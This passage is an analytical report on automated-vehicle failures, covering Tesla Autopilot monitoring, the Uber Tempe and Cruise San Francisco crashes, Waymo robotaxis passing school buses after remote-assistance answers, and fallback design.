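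NHTSA examined the same weakness across many crashes in EA22002, its engineering analysis of Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

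| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged the automated steering | 111 |
| The car left the road in low-grip conditions, such as on a wet surface | 145 |

The 211 frontal crashes are the clearest evidence of failed monitoring. In the 111 crashes after an inadvertent disengagement, some drivers may have been watching the road but believed the car was still steering. These totals cannot give a crash rate because they do not include the distance people drove with Autopilot on.

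NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, given how freely drivers could use the system. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Foreseeable misuse is relevant to whether a product is defective, because a manufacturer that can predict a kind of misuse may have to design against it.

Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a recall, 23V-838, in December 2023. The recall covered about two million cars and added software with more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers who used the automated steering. When NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the new software had crashed, and NHTSA's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.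 Opening the query did not establish that the remedy had failed, but the query's outcome bears on any claim that the recall fixed the problem.

### The employed safety operator in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe relied on an employee to watch the road. She had put her personal phone near the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip, and the NTSB found that it distracted her visually throughout. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route. Footage from an inward-facing camera shows her looking down towards the phone for an extended period as the car approached Elaine Herzberg. The employee looked up about a second before impact.

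The NTSB ruled out impairment, fatigue and inexperience with the system, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car's alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond, but the crash does not count as an impossible takeover because the operator's job was to watch the road and intervene without waiting for an alert. It would count as one at Level 3, where people may stop watching the road until the system alerts them.

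The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, its term for a lapse in monitoring caused by overreliance. It also found that Uber's supervision was ineffective and that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or taken effective measures against it. The camera showed investigators what she had done, but Uber did not use it to stop her in time. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, so nobody else was on board to notice the phone or watch the road.

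### Experiments on silent failures

Overreliance is hard to prove from a single crash. If investigators infer it only from a driver's failure to react to an obvious hazard, they are just relabelling that failure. Studies of many drivers provide some independent evidence. According to the NTSB, research on real roads has found that drivers using partial automation are more likely to do other things, and look away for longer, than when driving manually. In a survey of owners by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, the share comfortable with treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the manufacturer. A difference that large suggests design and marketing affect how much drivers trust a system, though brands may also attract different kinds of driver.

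In a silent failure, the automation makes a mistake without warning the driver. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), which the NTSB cites, describes a test-track experiment on such failures. Drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes, then a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes. A gaze log would have recorded these drivers as attentive, but apparently they saw the object and expected the car to deal with it.

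A more recent experiment at Delft University of Technology gave drivers a much more active role. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 licensed drivers aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car held 50 km/h while the drivers repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane rural road with oncoming vehicles. They could steer but had no control over the pedals. Each person drove one manual trial and eight automated ones, each under two minutes long.

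In every automated trial, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, as if the system had failed to detect the motorcycle. Half of these trials used shared control, in which the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. The other half used traded control, in which the automation handed over control when the driver applied more than a small torque (0.2 newton-metres) to the wheel, and began to take it back after the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

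The more the driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Participants also said they felt less in control when the automation resisted their steering or did not match their intentions, and more in control when it subtly guided them in the direction they wanted to go. This suggests that after a crash, investigators should check whether the automation resisted a driver who tried to intervene.

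However, the Delft study is weak evidence about overreliance. The experimenters told participants beforehand that the system might fail and that they would need to intervene. It then failed in every automated trial, so nobody had time to get used to a system that worked. George and colleagues also treat their results as preliminary evidence for a method, because their participants were few and similar in age and background. The 2018 test-track study is closer to the Ford crashes, where a long period without trouble came before a single failure.

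### Whether telling drivers to watch is enough

Manufacturers can object that a driver who ignores clear instructions is responsible for the result, and that the design is not at fault. Ford's manual, for example, makes the driver responsible for watching the road at all times and warns against using hand-held devices. The objection has some force as a matter of personal responsibility, and the NTSB put the driver's failure to respond first in both of its statements of probable cause.

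Instructions, though, have a poor record of preventing crashes. The NTSB cites decades of research from aviation and other industries showing that people are bad at monitoring automation for long periods. It also cites a study of hands-on systems by Mueller and colleagues in which drivers triggered the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Drivers may monitor less well as they gain experience, because each uneventful trip gives them more reason to trust the system. The NTSB therefore considers warnings of limited effect and wants manufacturers to design systems that keep drivers engaged.

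The Board supports this by saying that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either Ford crash. The claim is well supported for San Antonio, but for Philadelphia it conflicts with the Board's statement that it could not determine how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise.

One design the NTSB favours lets the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. Some versions hold the lane less precisely, so the driver notices and has a reason to stay involved. The Delft results suggest that the details of the design matter, since drivers disliked a system that resisted their steering. The approach works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allowed such corrections, but neither Ford driver was making any just before the crash.

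The evidence that engagement by design prevents crashes is less direct than the evidence that warnings fail, because the studies the NTSB cites for such designs mostly measure attention and behaviour. Manufacturers also cannot easily defend occasional lapses by arguing that partial automation makes driving safer overall. A 2024 study by Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, and did not find lower crash rates with partial automation. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems might do better.

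In March 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances away from the road, distinguishes the road from an object held in front of it, and alerts drivers early enough to keep each glance short. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles. These measures address the weaknesses seen in San Antonio and Philadelphia. They would not detect drivers like those on the test track in 2018, who looked straight at the obstacle and waited for the car to brake.

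## Wrong authorisation by a remote human

A driverless taxi has no supervisor on board, but a remote human may still influence whether it moves. This person responds only when a car sends a question, usually about a scene they have never seen before, whereas the drivers of the two Fords had to watch the road continuously. If the car acts on a wrong answer, this is an authorisation failure.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers how they use remote staff. His office published the replies together. The first is Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from Aurora, which develops driverless lorries. Waymo replied on 17 February and Tesla on 26 March.

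### From the car's question to its next move

At Waymo, according to the company's letter, a request for remote assistance goes through these steps:

1. The car's software sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation in which more context might help. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, so a request does not prove that the software was stuck.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars.
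3. The agent examines the scene with a tool that depends on the type of request. Waymo did not describe what appears on the screen. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote that its staff can see and hear what the car's system does, and can see what it intends to do.
4. The agent answers. The simplest tasks are checks, such as whether the car is empty or clean. More complex ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle.
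5. The car's software uses the answer or rejects it. The software controls the car throughout, and Waymo states that it resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies.

Waymo says its remote agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. As an example of its software checking an agent's suggestion, Waymo cites a video in which a car waits before taking the suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. If the connection fails, the car is meant to find a place to pull over, which is a form of fallback.

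Waymo calls the agent's contribution advice, but a factual answer can work as permission. If a car is waiting only because a bus may be loading children, it has no reason to keep waiting once the agent answers that the bus is not loading. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, is more explicit about giving permission. Its remote staff can approve manoeuvres that may take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", though the onboard software must still validate them.

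### What the companies disclosed

Markey's staff published their findings on 31 March in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). A trade article, School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, calls this a Senate investigation, but it is the work of one senator's office and not of a committee. The replies differ most on whether remote staff may drive:

| Company | Remote driving | Location of remote staff | Reported one-way delay |
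|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | None given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Tesla | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | None given |
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 ms |

Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car from the outer lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, at fixed steering angles. This comes close to remote driving, but Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

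All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, and the rate cannot be calculated from Waymo's staffing figures. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet drives more than 4 million miles in that time, or about 340 miles per agent-hour. If each request took ten seconds, the agents could handle roughly one per mile, but the true rate could be far lower.

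Markey's office also objected that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. The office also considers slow connections dangerous. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, but that research concerns remote driving, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. A car stopped and waiting for an answer can usually tolerate a longer delay than one that a human is steering remotely.

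### Crashes while remote staff drove Tesla's taxis

If a remote employee steers the car, their mistake is a driving error rather than a wrong authorisation. The two overlap because both usually begin with a stopped car that needs a human to get it moving again.

Tesla wrote that its remote operators take direct control only after every other option has failed. They can do so only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays an analysis by the website Electrek of the crash reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA. It lists these cases:

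| Date and place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The safety operator on board could not get the car to move. A remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A remote operator took over to help with navigation and hit a construction barrier. | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car hit a tree stump. | Not given |
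| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. A remote operator drove forward and hit the SUV. | About 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A remote operator drove through an alley between a utility pole and a large rubbish bin, and hit the bin. | About 1 mph |

The two August crashes caused only property damage, and neither car had passengers. All four known speeds are below Tesla's cap, which limits the force of a collision but does not help the operator judge a gap. At 9 mph a car travels about 4 feet in 300 milliseconds, so an operator whose video was delayed by that much would see the car about 4 feet behind its actual position. At 1 mph the error would be about 5 inches. Tesla has not disclosed its delay, so it is unclear whether delay contributed to any of the crashes.

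As with the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed, nobody can calculate a crash rate from these cases, because Tesla does not disclose how often or how far its remote operators drive, and NHTSA's reporting order does not cover sessions that ended safely. The five crashes are about 14% of the 36 robotaxi reports Tesla had filed, but that share does not measure the risk of remote driving. Even if the number of sessions were known, comparing them with ordinary driving would be unfair to the operators, who take over mainly when a car is stuck in an awkward place.

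### The Austin school bus

The clearest case of a possible wrong authorisation involved no crash. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident, which occurred at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026 on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas.

A school bus travelling west had stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms were out on the driver's side, next to oncoming traffic. The road has two through lanes in each direction and an eastbound left-turn lane. It has no physical divider, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

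An empty Waymo car travelling east in the left through lane was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three vehicles then overtook the bus using the next westbound lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them presumably with human drivers.

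This preliminary account, released on 3 March, gives no probable cause, and the NTSB had not published a final report by September 2026. When the investigation opened on 23 January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027. The NTSB is also examining similar incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

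### What the evidence settles so far

An investigator would need to answer the following questions before deciding why the car passed the bus:

| Question | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car detect the signals? | Unknown | It stopped, and its prompt shows that it had identified a possible school bus. Neither fact shows whether it had detected the lights or the stop arms. |
| Why did it send the question? | Unknown | Waymo's cars may send one when they are uncertain or when they could already proceed. |
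| What did the agent see? | Unknown | The NTSB has not described the images, the camera angle or the screen. |
| How long did the agent have? | Unknown | The NTSB gives no times for the prompt or the answer. One vehicle passed the bus in between. |
| Could the car reject the answer? | Known in general, unknown here | Waymo states that its software can reject suggestions, but not whether this covers an answer about a bus's signals. |
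| What would it have done without an answer? | Unknown | It might have stayed where it was, or resolved the question itself and moved off. |

The evidence also doesn't prove that the answer caused the car to move. Markey's office writes that the car relied on incorrect information from the agent, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The car waited until the answer arrived and then drove on, so it probably relied on the answer. Waymo's log should show whether the software used the answer or had reached its own conclusion.

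Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection delivered an outdated image. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, and Waymo's disclosure about foreign licences concerns its staff in the Philippines. The usual delay for its US centres is 150 milliseconds, but the stop arms stayed out long enough for several vehicles to pass. An outdated image could still have mattered if the tool showed a picture from before the arms came out. If the agent could see other traffic passing the bus, the agent might also have inferred that the bus was not loading, but the NTSB has not said what was in view.

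Waymo says its software can reject a remote agent's advice, but its examples concern physical danger, such as a suggested path that a cyclist is about to enter. On East Oltorf Street nobody was hit, and the path past the bus may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have let the car go. To stop the car, the software would have had to compare the agent's "No" with its own evidence about the bus's lights and stop arms.

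NHTSA had already asked for this kind of information about earlier incidents. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, it asked Waymo what role remote assistance plays around school buses and what criteria determine when a car or an agent may decide to pass one. It also requested the time of each request for help, video of every remote session involved, and an explanation of how Waymo changes the remote assistance interface. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives Waymo's deadline as 20 January, which was eight days after the Oltorf Street incident.

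### The fault that Waymo recalled

By then Waymo had recalled its software because of a different fault. NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October 2025 after a television report from Atlanta. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes a car that approached the right side of a bus from a side street on 22 September. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and along the bus's left side past the extended stop arm.

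In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo traced the fault to a feature that keeps its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and then move off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

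The feature itself was not new. Waymo attributed the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The release was in wide use by mid-September, and the sequence from there was as follows:

- On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded too early. Waymo later identified this as the first known case.
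- In October its engineers found the cause while examining a rise in illegal passes.
- On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule.
- Between 5 and 17 November Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars.
- On 2 December its Safety Board decided to conduct a recall.

The new software no longer prioritises keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

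Under this reference's classes, the recalled fault was an error of prediction and decision inside the car. Waymo did not mention remote assistance in the recall report. The Oltorf Street car also moved off too early, but only after sending a question to remote assistance and receiving an answer. Even if the fix had worked as intended, it might not have kept the car stopped, because the rule applies to a bus with active signals and the agent had said there were none. Waymo also included other, unspecified "enhancements" for school buses in the same software, and it is unclear whether the question to remote assistance was one of them or an older feature.

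### Incidents after the fix

The Austin school district wrote to Waymo on 20 November 2025 about 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year. According to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), the district wrote that five of them happened in November, after Waymo's updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

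Later cases leave less doubt. CBS News counted at least four violations in Austin between the update and the opening of the NTSB's investigation in January. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) put the Atlanta total at six in early December, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) put it at nine by late January.

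On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, reports that NHTSA had identified "a large number" of incidents and that most happened after 17 November 2025. The public does not know the total. NHTSA closed PE25013 in favour of the query, which is still open. The agency will use it to assess whether the remedy was adequate and, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes, to identify what caused the later incidents.

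A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate per mile had fallen sharply. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year after that. The fleet's weekly mileage also grew, from about 2 million in October 2025 to more than 4 million by February 2026. At the February pace, the fleet needed less than five weeks to match the mileage of those nine. But a complete remedy should have ended this type of incident, so the later cases need an explanation whatever the rate.

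Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and an illegal pass leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it and the authorities act. Waymo's first known case, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

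Waymo has also argued that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. It said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, that none of the incidents under investigation involved a collision, and that human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Comparing the two requires knowing how many times each group met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for its figure in December 2025.

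The recall probably repaired a real failure, since Waymo's engineers had linked a specific behaviour to a specific release, but there are several signs that this failure was not the only one. Atlanta's count began in May 2025, so some of its cases may predate the August release. Waymo also gave a different explanation for the case that prompted PE25013. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that, according to the company, the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach, which suggests a perception failure. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo would have little need for such data if the only fault were a rule about obstructing buses.

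Illegal passes of school buses may therefore have at least three causes: the car did not detect the signals, it wrongly decided to get out of the way, or a remote human gave it a wrong answer. If NHTSA counts them all as one problem, it could conclude that the fix failed when in fact other faults remained.

### Agent, prompt, cross-check or delegation

"Wrong authorisation" describes the likely sequence on East Oltorf Street but does not explain it. Four explanations are available, and each leads to a different repair:

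| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | A clear view of active signals, enough time, and a wrong answer | Training, supervision |
| Poor prompt | An ambiguous question, a poor image or no way to answer "cannot tell" | A better question and screen |
| Missing cross-check | The car had detected the signals and still accepted "No" | A rule for conflicts between the answer and the sensors |
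| Unsuitable task | No acceptable error rate for releasing a car past a school bus | Keep the car stopped, or require more than one answer |

Agent error is the easiest classification to make, because a human gave the wrong answer. Waymo's policy is to immediately decertify and retrain agents who make mistakes. That may be reasonable for the individual, but it would do little for safety if the next agent saw the same screen. Waymo also measures agents on both speed and correctness, so an investigator should find out whether time pressure played a part.

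The prompt combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could refer to either. It also omits that the car may drive past the bus if the agent answers "No". Separate questions about the lights and the stop arms would be harder to misread. The NTSB has not said what other information accompanied the prompt, so this criticism applies only to the wording.

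Investigators need the car's log to determine whether a cross-check was missing. If the software had detected the stop arms with high confidence, that detection contradicted the answer, and the software should not have accepted it. If the software had not detected them, it had nothing to check the answer against, and the failure began in perception.

The argument against delegating the decision is that a car that moves too early may hit a child, while one that waits unnecessarily only delays traffic. Even careful agents will sometimes be wrong. If cars sent 1,000 questions like this a week and agents answered 99.9% of them correctly, they would still give about one wrong answer a week. The figure of 1,000 is invented, because Waymo does not disclose how often its cars send them, but at any realistic error rate some cars will be released wrongly if a single answer is enough to release them.

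A car that never accepts correction might wait indefinitely behind a parked bus with a faulty stop arm. Stalled cars can also be dangerous. During a power cut in San Francisco, stalled Waymo cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet. As a compromise, a single agent could keep a car stopped, but the car could pass a possible school bus only if its own sensors agreed or a second person confirmed the agent's answer. This would slow down a small share of trips, but it would protect against both mistaken agents and badly worded prompts. The evidence so far supports this change more strongly than retraining the agent in Novi, because the change does not depend on knowing why the agent said "No".

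## Failures of fallback

A car waiting for a remote answer may have stopped in a dangerous place. Without a driver to take over, a Level 4 vehicle has to perform the fallback alone. It must detect that normal operation cannot continue, select a response (stopping in place, pulling over or driving on in a reduced mode), carry it out, and then determine when to stay still.

The right fallback depends on what triggered it. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a fallback in three groups: failures while the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, reaching the limits of that domain, and events the designers did not consider. A car with a failed sensor may still be able to reach the roadside, but a car with a person underneath it should not move.

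### Responses to a fault

Engineers commonly distinguish three kinds of system by what happens after a fault:

- A fail-operational system keeps providing its full function.
- A fail-degraded system keeps working with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed.
- A fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a defined safe state, which for a car usually means a stop.

In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found that many publications use terms such as "fail-operational" and "fail-safe" without defining them, and that existing definitions conflict. Some authors call a car fail-operational if it can drive just long enough to stop safely, which is close to what others mean by fail-safe. Whether the term applies also depends on which part of the system is being described. A computer that shuts down after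 a fault no longer works, but the car is still fail-operational if a second computer takes over completely. An investigator should therefore describe what the vehicle did and not rely on the label.

Cruise, whose driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, planned for all three kinds of response. The inquiry documents that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator include its five "degraded states":

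| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Continue until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and return for repair |
| DS3 | Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop, steering away from places such as junctions |
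| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

By the common definitions, DS1 is fail-operational, DS2 is fail-degraded and the other three are fail-safe. As faults become more severe, there are fewer places where the car can stop.

The stop at the end of a fallback is called the minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin explain that this is only the least risky state available in the circumstances and is not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, because minimising a risk requires estimating it first.

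### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise filed the two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise also supplied most of the data.

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street at Market Street. The Cruise car was in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both cars drove across Market Street. A pedestrian had entered the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then paused in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver later fled.

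Exponent reconstructed the sequence, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet before the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her; the software registers a side impact |
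| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | First stop |
| 1.83 | – | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | – | Her body resists the car's movement and traction control activates |
| 5.8 | – | A mismatch in wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state, which starts a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop, about 20 feet further on |

The car reached 7.7 mph while dragging her. She survived with severe injuries.

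The first impact raises a question about prediction rather than fallback. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided contact if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact. It also wrote that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that command was needed. Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing, since they would have needed at least 1.1 seconds to react once she landed in the lane and about as long again to brake. Koopman notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car had also accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be clear in time.

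### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, the point of impact and the likely severity. In this case, the correct response was to make an emergency stop and stay in place. The software treated side impacts as less severe, and after one the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic.

The software located the impact using the positions it had tracked for nearby objects just beforehand. By then, the lidar sensors it relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. Exponent identified this error as the root cause of the second movement.

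This outcome required a second error. The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the response to a side impact should have left it there. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software determined that the car had not reached an acceptable place to stop.

According to Exponent, the Cruise software's trouble classifying the pedestrian did not affect its response, because after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. A changing label was central to the failure at Tempe, but improving only the labels would not have fixed Cruise's fallback.

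The car stopped dragging her because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault. The software had briefly detected her legs under the car but did not classify or track them, although they were visible to a side camera throughout. Without the wheel-speed mismatch, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. It took 3 seconds to stop from no more than 7.7 mph, but would have taken about 0.8 seconds at the 0.44 g it averaged when braking for the first stop. Koopman points out that Exponent calls this an "immediate stop", although the car's degraded state provides for a gradual one.

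Koopman's main criticism is that the car paused for only a twentieth of a second between its first stop and the pull-over. It had recently tracked a pedestrian, lost her and hit something, so he thinks it should have stayed still until remote assistance allowed it to move. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One operator later described hearing the bumps, according to an internal interviewer's notes. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators to verify this, and Fortune (2024) reports that the inquiry never fully established what they saw.

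Under a rule like Koopman's, cars would block traffic after minor bumps while waiting for a human, and the school bus incident in Austin shows that the human can be wrong. But waiting ten seconds would have let the operators see the scene before the car moved, and at a city junction at night it would have delayed traffic only slightly. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

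### The recall

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed on 7 November, covered 950 driverless systems, with software dating back to October 2021. It describes the defect as the car pulling over after a collision when it should have stayed still, which could happen if the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise's remedy was to update its collision-detection software. The company told NHTSA that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October.

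Cruise's software update addresses the misjudged impact, but the filing's description of the defect omits the mislabelled map and the lack of any pause before the car moved. Cruise used past driving data and simulations to determine when the fault could recur. These methods can test circumstances that engineers think of, so it is hard to rule out a different collision that the software would also misjudge.

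NHTSA had meanwhile opened a preliminary evaluation, PE23018, of how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, after two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Unlike the recall, the evaluation also covered how the cars behaved before a collision.

### What Cruise told regulators

On the night of the crash, early news reports blamed the Cruise car and omitted the Nissan, and Cruise's managers concentrated on correcting those reports. They had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but not the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, the managers did not yet know about the second movement when they issued a press statement at 12:53 a.m.

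At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues on an internal channel that the car had moved again with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the day's meetings with NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and city officials. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging at those meetings and let the "video speak for itself". Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. NHTSA received a copy within hours. Cruise never told the media about the dragging, even after it had the full video.

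The omission affected the classification of the crash. Without the second movement, the crash looks like a hit-and-run in which a robotaxi braked for a person thrown into its path, with no sign of a fallback failure to investigate.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. It also reports that the US Department of Justice was among the bodies investigating. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a press report that Cruise paid the pedestrian more than $8 million.

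Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Its finding on intent deserves caution because the firm interviewed no regulators, could not determine for certain which video the DMV had seen, and was working for Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors. Smith (2024) observes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report contains nothing on General Motors' internal discussions.

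### A collision after which the car stayed still

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how she got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road between the front of that car and a large SUV. The Waymo was approaching from the other direction at 17 mph. It braked, hit her with its right front corner and stopped in its lane almost immediately.

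The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

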